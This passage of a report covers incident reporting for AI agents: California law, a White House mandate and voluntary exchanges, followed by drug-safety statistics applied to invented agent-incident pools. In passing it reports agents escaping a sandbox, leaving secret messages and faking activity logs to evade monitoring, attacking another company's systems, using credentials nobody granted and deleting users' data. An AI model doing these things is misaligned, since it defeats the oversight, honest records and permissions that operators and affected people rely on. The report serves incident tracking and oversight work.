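Three of the four definitions are easy to rule out, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The fourth, on deception, is harder to rule out. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

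Clearer evidence on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI came only in late August, after Snow had testified. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deception to get around monitoring, although officials could still reply that it did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but the facts that determine whether it is reportable may take longer to establish.

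Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The White House's demand

The federal government made a much broader demand in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It calls the process "not optional", but they note that it specifies no penalty or means of enforcement.

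No reporting statute backs the demand. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that Congress had not settled what an incident is, how companies should report one or who should investigate. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime. But at a House hearing on 2 December, members indicated that existing legislation might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

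The task force has assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to design a reporting process. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and end in mid-February 2027. Meanwhile, three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, found no adopted rule.

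It isn't clear that anyone outside government would see the results. The White House's earlier framework, which it showed to companies in August, had no process for public reporting. A federal standard could also mean that California receives fewer reports. SB 53 lets the state designate federal rules as a substitute for its own if they are at least as strict, and those rules need not require any report to California, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

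### Voluntary channels

The most ambitious voluntary scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft on 4 August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face and Red Hat among the contributors. The draft invites AI developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and companies that only use agents, among others. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

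Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so if an agent attacks a real company because it believes it is in a simulation, its operator would still have to report the attack.

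Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure (Cybersecurity Dive). They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days "when appropriate", and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. That would fill in many fields that are blank in public records today.

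The triggers suit security failures better than ordinary mistakes. The Hugging Face intrusion plainly meets them, and the visa applications probably do. Replit's deleted database probably doesn't, because the agent was working on its own user's system and leaked nothing, and the deletion of folder "A B" probably doesn't either. A pool built on SAFE would collect break-ins but miss most unrequested deletions, unless the near-miss clause turns out to be broad.

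SAFE is still a proposal. The website for the Open Secure AI Alliance's campaign *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments in September, and SAFE does not appear to have started work since.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a small information exchange. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what they may share: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

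The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year, but it gives no figures for how much they share. Six developers that together serve a large part of the market could pool many agent sessions. But the agreement's scope is deliberately narrow, and an agent wrongly deleting a folder would be hard to fit into any of its categories. Companies that use agents but don't develop them are not members.

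Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which was founded on the idea that companies repeat one another's mistakes because nobody keeps a shared record of them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a form designed to send one report about a flaw or incident to every organisation that needs it. At its launch in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. In September, OpenAI unveiled its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). If every developer writes its own framework, outsiders will find it hard to compare their incident counts.

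### What a pilot gets for reporting

Companies may report voluntarily because they want to see other members' reports or expect the story to come out anyway. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. Fear of exposure is a weak motive for reporting the mild, odd failures that a pool most needs, because no outsider would see an agent delete a folder on its user's own machine.

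People who work in aviation have a stronger motive to report incidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the database, and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter.

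By regulation, the FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the mistake from somebody else. This protection does not apply if the pilot committed a crime, caused an accident, showed a lack of competence, or had another violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a self-interested reason to report their mistakes promptly.

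SAFE's promoters often cite this system. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows its model, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. This mixes up two parts of aviation safety. NASA's system relies mainly on written accounts of events that ended without an accident, while flight recorders are used chiefly to investigate accidents, for which the system gives no immunity. SAFE would ask companies for data similar to a flight recorder's without offering the protection that pilots get for reporting to NASA.

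SAFE would keep the first report confidential, but the public report that may follow within 30 days would often identify the company. SAFE offers no immunity. Axios found no formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that those who report in good faith will not suffer for it. SAFE could not create one by itself. Its members could agree not to use reports against one another, but that agreement would not bind a regulator or an outsider whom an agent had harmed.

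The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing information, and Nvidia's Julien Soriano says there has been "very little pushback". But companies that share threat intelligence are usually describing someone else's attack on them, whereas in many agent incidents the reporting company could be the defendant. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a growing number of lawsuits and inquiries across the industry. These legal risks may discourage other companies from reporting incidents.

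Even ordinary threat sharing in the United States depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. The Act is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Renewing it would help with reports of break-ins, but its central category, "cyber threat indicators", probably does not cover an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes its own user's files.

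At its November meeting, the White House task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software vendor Emergent, says the task force also urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. This claim remains unconfirmed, and the Reuters account relayed by EconoTimes mentions no new legal protection.

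GovAI recommends pilot schemes for safe harbours. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of bond that developers pay at the start and get back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

The FAA's terms would need to change to fit AI companies. A careful pilot can go five years without a violation, but a company that runs millions of agent sessions probably can't, so requiring a five-year clean record would soon exclude the organisations with the most to report. The limits of the immunity seem worth copying, since the FAA waives only its own penalties and an injured passenger can still sue. A regulator could waive fines for an AI developer that reports promptly and leave Hugging Face free to claim for its losses.

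### Should near misses be compulsory?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, and governments to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Hugging Face, for example, waited five days to learn whose agent had attacked it.

Probability supports this proposal. The hundred hypothetical organisations were almost certain to see at least three cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour between them. If the behaviour causes damage only one time in twenty and the law requires reports only of damage, the expected number of reported cases falls from ten to 0.5, and the chance of three or more falls to 1.4%. Requiring reports only of deaths or billion-dollar losses would slow detection further.

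The Frontier Model Forum argues against broad triggers for mandatory reporting because too many reports could obscure the important ones, and companies that interpret a vague definition differently would produce figures that can't be compared. It thinks near misses should be reported through voluntary channels, and warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can create a legal duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in the outcome because a mandatory scheme would burden them, but its point about definitions is sound.

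The burden may be smaller than it sounds. AI companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If 20,000 of those reached a central office and each took a reviewer an hour (an invented figure), the work would occupy about eleven people for a year. Full investigations would take far longer, but few near misses would need one. A large number of minor reports is a serious problem for an office that must read and act on each of them, but less so for software that counts coded fields, provided everyone codes them in the same way.

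Other industries rarely rely on a single reporting channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It describes a reporting system by seven choices: its policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, how it enforces reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is submitted. It offers considerations for designers rather than recommending one system. The paper gives mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels different roles, and it separates systems run by regulators from those run by agencies with no power to regulate, a distinction that also exists in aviation.

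Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other reporting systems to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reports. In the American drug safety system, for example, doctors and patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The closest equivalent for agents would require developers to forward incident reports from their customers. This would capture incidents at companies such as Uber without imposing a new legal duty on every business that uses an agent.

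For near misses, a compromise might be to require counts instead of full reports. Each month, a company would report how many times each model showed each type of behaviour, using shared definitions, and keep the underlying logs in case someone asked for them. Counts would take reviewers little effort and reveal less about the company's business, although they could still embarrass a company if it is named. However, outsiders could not tell separate failures from repeats of one fault until the company opened its logs.

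## Finding over-reported behaviours with proportional reporting ratios

Monthly counts of each model's behaviours leave out a lot, but the simplest drug safety statistics need nothing else. These statistics measure *disproportionality*, the extent to which reports of a model–behaviour pair exceed the number expected, which is estimated from the reports alone.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a pool holds 20,000 reports. Of these, 1,000 name model X, 60 concern an agent using credentials that nobody gave it, and 9 do both. The numbers in this and later examples about agents are invented.

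| | Used credentials nobody gave it | Any other behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | *a* = 9 | *b* = 991 | 1,000 |
| All other models | *c* = 51 | *d* = 18,949 | 19,000 |
| Total | 60 | 19,940 | 20,000 |

Each report goes into one cell, even if it mentions several models or behaviours. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft *Guideline on the use of statistical signal detection methods* (2006) explains that counting each reaction separately would make the results look more certain than they are.

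In an ordinary medical study, the second row would contain people who had not taken the drug. A database of side effects has no such people, so "not exposed" has to mean "took some other drug" (Suling and Pigeot, 2012, *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*).

Model X accounts for one report in 20. If model and behaviour were unrelated, it should also account for about one in 20 of the credential reports. The *expected count*, *E*, is therefore 60 × 1,000 / 20,000 = 3, and the *observed count*, *O*, is 9. Analysts usually express the excess as one of two ratios:

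- The *proportional reporting ratio* is PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)].
- The *reporting odds ratio* is ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*), which equals *ad* / *bc*.

Credentials account for 0.9% of model X's reports and 0.268% of the other models' reports, so the PRR is 3.35. The ROR divides odds of 9 to 991 by odds of 51 to 18,949, which gives 3.37. Both are slightly higher than *O*/*E*, which is 3, because *E* is calculated from a total that includes model X's nine cases.

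The two ratios nearly agree here because the behaviour is rare. If it made up half of model X's reports and a quarter of the other models' reports, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3. Even so, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites studies in which different ratios performed about equally well once analysts set a suitable threshold for each.

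### How much could be luck?

The ratio is based on only nine reports, so it needs a confidence interval. For the PRR, the standard error of its natural logarithm is *s* = √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)], which is 0.36 for model X. Dividing and multiplying the PRR by e^(1.96*s*) gives a 95% interval of 1.66 to 6.79. For the ROR, *s* = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), and the interval is 1.66 to 6.87.

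Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/*a*, which is 1/9 here, so collecting more reports about other models would help very little. Even with unlimited data on everything else, the interval from nine cases would still extend a factor of about 1.9 above and below the estimate.

The chi-squared test checks whether the whole table differs from what chance would produce. Its statistic is calculated by squaring the gap between the observed and expected counts in each cell, dividing by the expected count, and adding the four results. The gap is 6 in every cell of this table. Yates's correction reduces each gap by 0.5, because counts are whole numbers and the theoretical curve is smooth. The total is 5.5² × (1/3 + 1/997 + 1/57 + 1/18,943), or 10.6. Without the correction it would be 12.7.

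With an expected count as low as 3, the test is only approximate. A direct calculation is easier to interpret. If each of the 60 credential reports had a 1-in-20 chance of naming model X, the probability of nine or more naming it would be about 3 in 1,000.

### Evans's thresholds

Evans and colleagues require a signal to have at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Model X meets all three criteria. If a curator found that three of its nine reports were duplicates, the PRR would still meet its threshold at 2.2, but chi-squared would fall to 2.6 and the pair would no longer qualify.

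The chi-squared threshold of 4 has a statistical basis. *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, a 2026 study of FDA reports, explains that it is rounded from 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. The other two thresholds seem to be practical judgements. The European Medicines Agency adopted all three in its 2006 draft, but called them "empirical" and said there was no gold standard.

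Evans and colleagues tried the criteria on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and found 481 signals for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. Since most of the signals were known side effects, the method seems to pick up real reactions, but heavily reported drugs are the easiest to test it on, and these percentages don't show how many reactions it missed.

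In *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, Candore, Monzon and colleagues ran a much larger test on the EU's database, using the ROR and a list of 37,154 known reactions.

| | At least three reports | At least five reports |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical signals | 46,309 | 30,483 |
| Signals that matched a known reaction | 4,577 (9.9%) | 4,143 (13.6%) |
| Share of all known reactions found | 12.3% | 11.2% |

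The last row makes the method look worse than it is, because four in five of the known reactions had no reports in the database. Among the 7,256 with at least one report, the three-report rule found 63%. Some of the unmatched signals may also have been real reactions that nobody had yet confirmed. But for reactions that became known only after a drug went on sale, which are the closest to what investigators would look for in an agent pool, 3% of signals matched. Investigators would probably spend most of their time on false leads.

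Raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 15,826 signals and lost only 434 matches. That looks worthwhile, but it would be less so for a small pool. The hundred organisations that shared only one case in ten had an 8% chance of collecting at least three reports of their rare behaviour, and only a 0.4% chance of collecting at least five.

### Thousands of tables at once

An analyst who doesn't know which behaviour to look for has to build a table for every pair of model and behaviour. Suling and Pigeot give the example of a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions, which needs 225 million tables. An agent pool with 50 models and 200 behaviours would need 10,000.

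Some pairs will meet all of Evans's thresholds by chance. With the totals in the model X example, a pair needs seven reports to meet them, and it has about a 3% chance of getting that many if model and behaviour are unrelated. A thousand such pairs would produce about 30 false signals. Three reports are enough only when the expected count is below about 0.75.

Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, warn that the PRR and ROR inflate the share of false discoveries because they treat each pair separately. One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each pair. For instance, *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of severe muscle breakdown, required more than 100 reports per drug and adjusted its significance test for the number of comparisons. A 100-report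 rule suits a huge database and a well-known reaction, but it would defeat the purpose of pooling data to find rare behaviours.

Tan and colleagues also describe a likelihood ratio test that tests many behaviours together. For each model, the analyst scores each behaviour by how much better the data fit if it has its own reporting rate, and keeps the highest score. The analyst then simulates many tables with the same totals but no real associations, and records the highest score in each. The model has a signal only if its highest score exceeds nearly all of the simulated ones. This takes more computing than a PRR but needs no extra data.

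The rarest behaviours may be reported for only one model. If the pool receives ten reports of a new behaviour and all ten name model X, *c* is zero and the PRR would require dividing by zero. The European Medicines Agency's 2006 draft entered 99.9 in such cases. The antibiotic study instead added 0.5 to every cell, which here would give an ROR of about 400. Neither number is a real estimate. It is more useful to compare the ten reports received with the 0.5 expected. Bayesian methods avoid such extreme ratios by pulling estimates that rest on few reports towards "no association".

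### What the ratio leaves out

A PRR of 3.35 does not mean that model X is 3.35 times as likely as other models to use credentials nobody gave it, because the table doesn't count sessions.

Suppose model X's developer fixes its most common faults, so that its other reports fall from 991 to 496 while the nine credential cases stay the same. Credential cases now make up 1.8% of its reports, and the PRR rises from 3.35 to 6.64. Model X is safer and no more likely to misuse credentials, but its PRR has nearly doubled. If every kind of incident became twice as common for model X, its PRR would not change.

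Analysts also can't use the ratio to detect a fault that all models share. If the other models had 171 credential reports among their 19,000 instead of 51, the behaviour would make up 0.9% of their reports too. The pool would then hold three times as many reports of credential misuse, but the PRR would be exactly 1. Analysts therefore also need to track the total number of reports of each behaviour over time.

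A low ratio doesn't prove safety either. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating an unusually low ratio as a sign that a drug protects against a reaction, because people may be less likely to report the reaction. Many reports about something else can also mask a real problem.

Drug researchers still use these ratios to compare risks. In *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, Wei, Lai and Zheng (2026) set out to compare the neurological risks of several cancer drugs, and found an ROR for nervous system disorders of 4.57 for entrectinib and 1.22 for crizotinib. The data can't show that entrectinib is almost four times as dangerous to the nervous system. The mix of people reporting also differed, with physicians filing 73% of the reports on entrectinib and 50% of those on crizotinib. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against such comparisons unless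 researchers can show that people report both drugs equally often and in the same way. Ranking AI developers by their PRRs would have the same flaw.

The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guidance notes that proportional reporting ratios correlate with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation as moderate to weak and limited to certain kinds of reaction. If nothing better is available, the ratios may still help in choosing which pair to investigate first.

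### Compared with what?

So far, the comparison group has been every other model in the pool. Now suppose model X is a coding agent, and 4,000 of the 19,000 other reports also concern coding agents. The files that coding agents read often contain passwords and keys, so users of these agents report this behaviour much more often.

| Model X compared with | Credential reports | Share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
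| All other models | 51 of 19,000 | 0.27% | 3.35 |
| Other coding agents | 40 of 4,000 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Agents that do other work | 11 of 15,000 | 0.07% | 12.3 |

The same nine reports can therefore make model X look slightly better than average, clearly worse or alarming. The comparison with other coding agents is the fairest test of whether model X differs from its competitors, but the resulting PRR of 0.90 doesn't rule out a problem. Coding agents as a group, including model X, have 49 credential reports out of 5,000, which gives them a PRR of 13.4 against all other agents. The cause seems to be the work coding agents do or the permissions they have, rather than one model, and a company could respond by keeping credentials out of the agents' reach.

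A cancer drug may show a signal for heart damage when researchers compare it with all other drugs. If they compare it only with other cancer drugs, many of which also harm the heart, the signal may disappear even though the danger is real. Cutroneo and colleagues, who give this example, recommend choosing the comparisons in advance, starting with the whole database and then using narrower comparisons to check for particular biases.

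The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guidance is more favourable to subgroup analysis. In large international databases, analysing groups such as regions or age bands separately found more real reactions and produced fewer false signals than analysing everything together. The guidance adds that small databases may not benefit, because splitting them leaves too few cases in each group. A new pool of agent incidents would be small, so analysts should probably start with the whole database and then analyse it by type of work as a second check.

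Another possible comparison is an earlier version of the same model. Its users and tools would often be similar, so a change in the ratio might be due to something that the update broke. But many of the old version's reports may be about faults that the update fixed, and the new version's other ratios would then rise even if the behaviours they measure had not become more common.

### Current guidance

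For routine screening, the 2017 guidance recommends using the lower bound of the confidence interval rather than the ratio. It cites evidence that a threshold on the lower bound works better alone than with a second threshold on the ratio, such as Evans's PRR of 2. The lower bound should only need to exceed 1, because a higher threshold could hide reactions whose risk a drug raises only modestly. If there are too many false signals, analysts should raise the minimum number of reports instead. Model X also passes this test, with a lower bound of 1.66.

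Under the guidance, organisations should also test their thresholds on their own database and retest them as the mix of products changes. This would be difficult at first for a pool of agent incident data, which has no equivalent of the 37,154 known drug reactions. Its operators could start with faults developers have already confirmed, such as the calculator hacking OpenAI documented, and check how many the statistics would have found and how early.

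READUS-PV is a standard for publishing the results. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on 14 items that a paper should report, plus four for its abstract. The checklist gives no recommendations on how to conduct an analysis.

Cutroneo and colleagues cite two reviews that gave reason to want a standard. Many of the 100 randomly chosen studies in the first overstated the evidence for causation or based clinical advice on it. Most of the 92 studies in the second did not adequately account for testing many pairs at once.

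It is not yet clear how much the checklist helps. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 commentary, calls its value in reducing false positives "speculative". Still, some researchers have adopted it. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a 2026 study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, includes a completed checklist and the analysis code. It also reports that the researchers removed 3.4 million duplicates from 21.6 million raw records, so another team can check this step, which might have changed every ratio.

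The operators of a pool of agent incident data could adopt most of this. They would need to publish the model versions they combined, the edition of their behaviour dictionary, their rule for merging duplicates and their comparison group. They should also publish how many pairs they tested, because one signal from ten pairs is much stronger evidence than one from ten thousand.

### Has anyone tried this on AI?

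There appears to be no published PRR or ROR for AI incidents of any kind, except possibly in research on medical devices, some of which contain AI.

The closest work is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). It presents a method for checking whether any group of people appears more often in reports about a single system, such as an algorithm that approves loans, than among that system's users. The check is repeated as reports arrive. In tests on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data behind the original findings.

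Unlike a PRR, their method requires knowing the make-up of the whole user population, but it can support a conclusion about risk. Suppose agents with access to a command line account for 20% of a model's sessions but 50% of its incident reports, which is 2.5 times their share of use. If they generate at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual incident as the average agent, their true risk is at least 2.5 / 1.25 = 2 times the average. The result depends on that assumption about reporting, but the assumption is explicit.

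Existing analyses of AI incident databases mostly count incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), for example, lists the companies with the most entries in the AI Incident Database as Tesla (39), Facebook (36) and Google (28). It gives no expected counts, so readers can't tell whether any company has an unusual number of a particular kind of incident.

Kumar and colleagues' registry is detailed enough to try a PRR, but with only 487 records the result would mean little. If a vendor accounted for 5% of the records and a behaviour for 2%, the expected number of records involving both would be about 0.5. Three such records would then be enough for a statistical signal, and all three could come from the same researcher's blog.

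## Bayesian shrinkage for pairs with few reports

Suppose the invented pool of 20,000 reports also covers model Y, a little-used model with 20 reports. Fifty reports are about an agent emailing a private file to a stranger, and one of those is about model Y. If model and behaviour were unrelated, the expected count would be 20 × 50 / 20,000 = 0.05. The observed count is 1, so *O*/*E* is 20 and the PRR is 20.4.

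One report gives model Y a PRR six times that of model X, which had nine credential reports against an expected three. Without that one report, model Y's PRR would be zero.

Model Y also passes most of the usual tests. Its chi-squared is 4.06, just above Evans's threshold of 4, and the 95% interval for its PRR runs from 3.0 to 141. Only the rule requiring at least three reports keeps it off the list of signals.

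A report like this one is unsurprising in a large pool. A pair with an expected count of 0.05 has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one report by chance alone. If half of a pool's 10,000 pairs had this expected count, about 240 of them would have at least one report, and each of those would have at least twenty times as many reports as expected. Real databases contain many such pairs. The statistician William DuMouchel analysed the FDA's reports in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), using a table with millions of cells, most of which held a 0 or a 1.

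*Shrinkage*, the Bayesian remedy, pulls estimates towards "no association", hard when there is little data and hardly at all when there is plenty.

### Adding half a report

Bayesian statistics starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Here the unknown quantity is *λ*, the ratio that *O*/*E* would approach if the pool kept collecting reports under the same conditions indefinitely. If the model and the behaviour are unrelated, *λ* is 1.

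The simplest version makes two assumptions. The observed count follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λE*, so the probability of *O* reports is proportional to *λ*^*O* e^(−*λE*). The prior for *λ* is a gamma distribution with shape ½ and rate ½. This has a mean of 1 and a density proportional to *λ*^(−½) e^(−*λ*/2). Multiplying the two expressions gives

*λ*^(*O* − ½) e^(−*λ*(*E* + ½)),

which is another gamma distribution, with shape *O* + ½ and rate *E* + ½. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the new estimate of the ratio is (*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½). As R Documentation's *Information component* explains, the prior acts like half a report received where half a report was due.

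The formula lowers the estimate from 20 to 1.5 / 0.55 = 2.7 for model Y, and from 3 to 9.5 / 3.5 = 2.7 for model X. It is a weighted average of *O*/*E* and 1, with a weight of *E* / (*E* + ½) on *O*/*E*. That weight is 9% for model Y and 86% for model X.

Adding 0.5 also avoids the division by zero that makes the PRR undefined when every report of a behaviour involves the same model. With ten such reports and an expected count of 0.5, the estimate is (10 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 10.5.

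### The information component

The *information component*, or IC, is the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio:

IC = log₂[(*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½)]

An IC of 0 means the pool received as many reports of a pair as expected. Each extra point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports, so an IC of 1 means twice as many as expected and −1 means half as many. According to Suling and Pigeot, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the IC on the World Health Organization's database.

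Model Y has an IC of 1.45 and model X has 1.44, so the IC alone doesn't separate them. What separates them is the uncertainty. IC025 is the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, and analysts usually count a pair as a signal if IC025 is above 0. Niklas Norén and colleagues published an approximation that needs only a pocket calculator:

IC025 ≈ IC − 3.3 (*O* + ½)^(−½) − 2 (*O* + ½)^(−3/2)

For model Y this is 1.45 − 2.69 − 1.09 = −2.3, so there is no signal. For model X it is 1.44 − 1.07 − 0.07 = 0.30, so there is a signal. The gamma distribution gives exact values of −2.35 and 0.35. Converted back into ratios, model Y's interval runs from 0.2 to 8.5 and model X's from 1.3 to 4.7.

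The exact formula also determines how low the expected count must be for a given number of reports to make a signal:

| Reports received | Expected count must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No value is low enough |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3.95 |

Evans and colleagues had to add a separate rule requiring at least three reports, but with Bayesian shrinkage this minimum follows from the prior. R Documentation gives the minimum as more than three reports. That is slightly too strict, because its own formula gives a signal at exactly three reports if the expected count is low enough.

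The PRR flagged model Y partly because its interval relies on an approximation that fails with a single report. An exact Poisson interval for one report starts at 0.025 / *E*, which is 0.5 for model Y, and would not have flagged it. But exact intervals still produce false alarms for even rarer pairs. If the expected count were 0.001, the exact interval for a single report would start at 25, and a pool with 10,000 such pairs would produce about ten of these results by chance. With shrinkage, the estimated ratio for one report cannot exceed 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, however low the expected count.

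### DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker

The half report is a convention, and the IC applies it to every database alike. DuMouchel's method, the *gamma-Poisson shrinker*, instead works out from the database itself how much to shrink. It has five steps:

1. Calculate *O* and *E* for every pair in the database.
2. Assume that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. In practice one of these usually describes ordinary pairs, with ratios near 1 or below, and the other describes a smaller group with more varied and often higher ratios. The mixture has five unknown numbers: a shape and a rate for each distribution, and the share of pairs that belong to the first.
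3. Search for the five numbers that make the whole set of observed counts most probable. For each pair, the model predicts counts from a mixture of two negative binomial distributions, so a computer can calculate this probability directly.
4. Update the prior for each pair. Each gamma distribution gains *O* in its shape and *E* in its rate, as in the simple version. The shares change too, in favour of whichever distribution better predicted the count.
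5. Summarise the posterior with two numbers. The *EBGM* (empirical Bayes geometric mean) is e raised to the average of ln *λ*. *EB05* is the value that *λ* has only a 5% chance of falling below.

Suppose that fitting the distributions to an invented pool puts 90% of pairs in an ordinary group, with a gamma distribution of shape 4 and rate 4 (mean 1), and 10% in an unusual group, with a gamma distribution of shape 1 and rate 0.2 (mean 5). If a pair's expected count is 0.05, its chance of exactly one report is 4.7% in the ordinary group and 16% in the unusual group. Model Y's single report therefore raises the probability that its pair belongs to the unusual group from 10% to 0.1 × 0.16 / (0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.047), or 27%.

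The average of ln *λ* is 0.107 if model Y is in the ordinary group and 1.809 if it is in the unusual one. Weighting these by 73% and 27% gives 0.574, so the EBGM is e^0.574, or 1.8. The same steps for model X give an EBGM of 2.0.

| | Model Y | Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and expected reports | 1 and 0.05 | 9 and 3 |
| PRR | 20.4 | 3.35 |
| (*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| IC, with IC025 | 1.45 (−2.3) | 1.44 (0.30) |
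| EBGM, with EB05 | 1.8 (0.53) | 2.0 (1.15) |

Cutroneo and colleagues give the usual threshold for this method as an EB05 of at least 2. Model X's EB05 is well below that, although its IC025 makes it a signal. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals* (2026) describes the EBGM as the most conservative of the popular methods, but in this example much of the conservatism comes from the threshold, since model X would pass if the EB05 threshold were 1. An EB05 of 2 requires good evidence that a pair is reported at least twice as often as expected, whereas an IC025 above 0 requires only good evidence of some excess.

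On real data the shrinkage can be severe. The FDA, which uses an extended version of the method for drugs and food, gives an example in which a pair with one report has an *O*/*E* of 10,000 but an EBGM close to 1. Pairs with two reports reached an EBGM above 5 only when *O*/*E* was about 10,000. Pairs with ten reports reached it at an *O*/*E* of about 100, and pairs with twenty at about 10.

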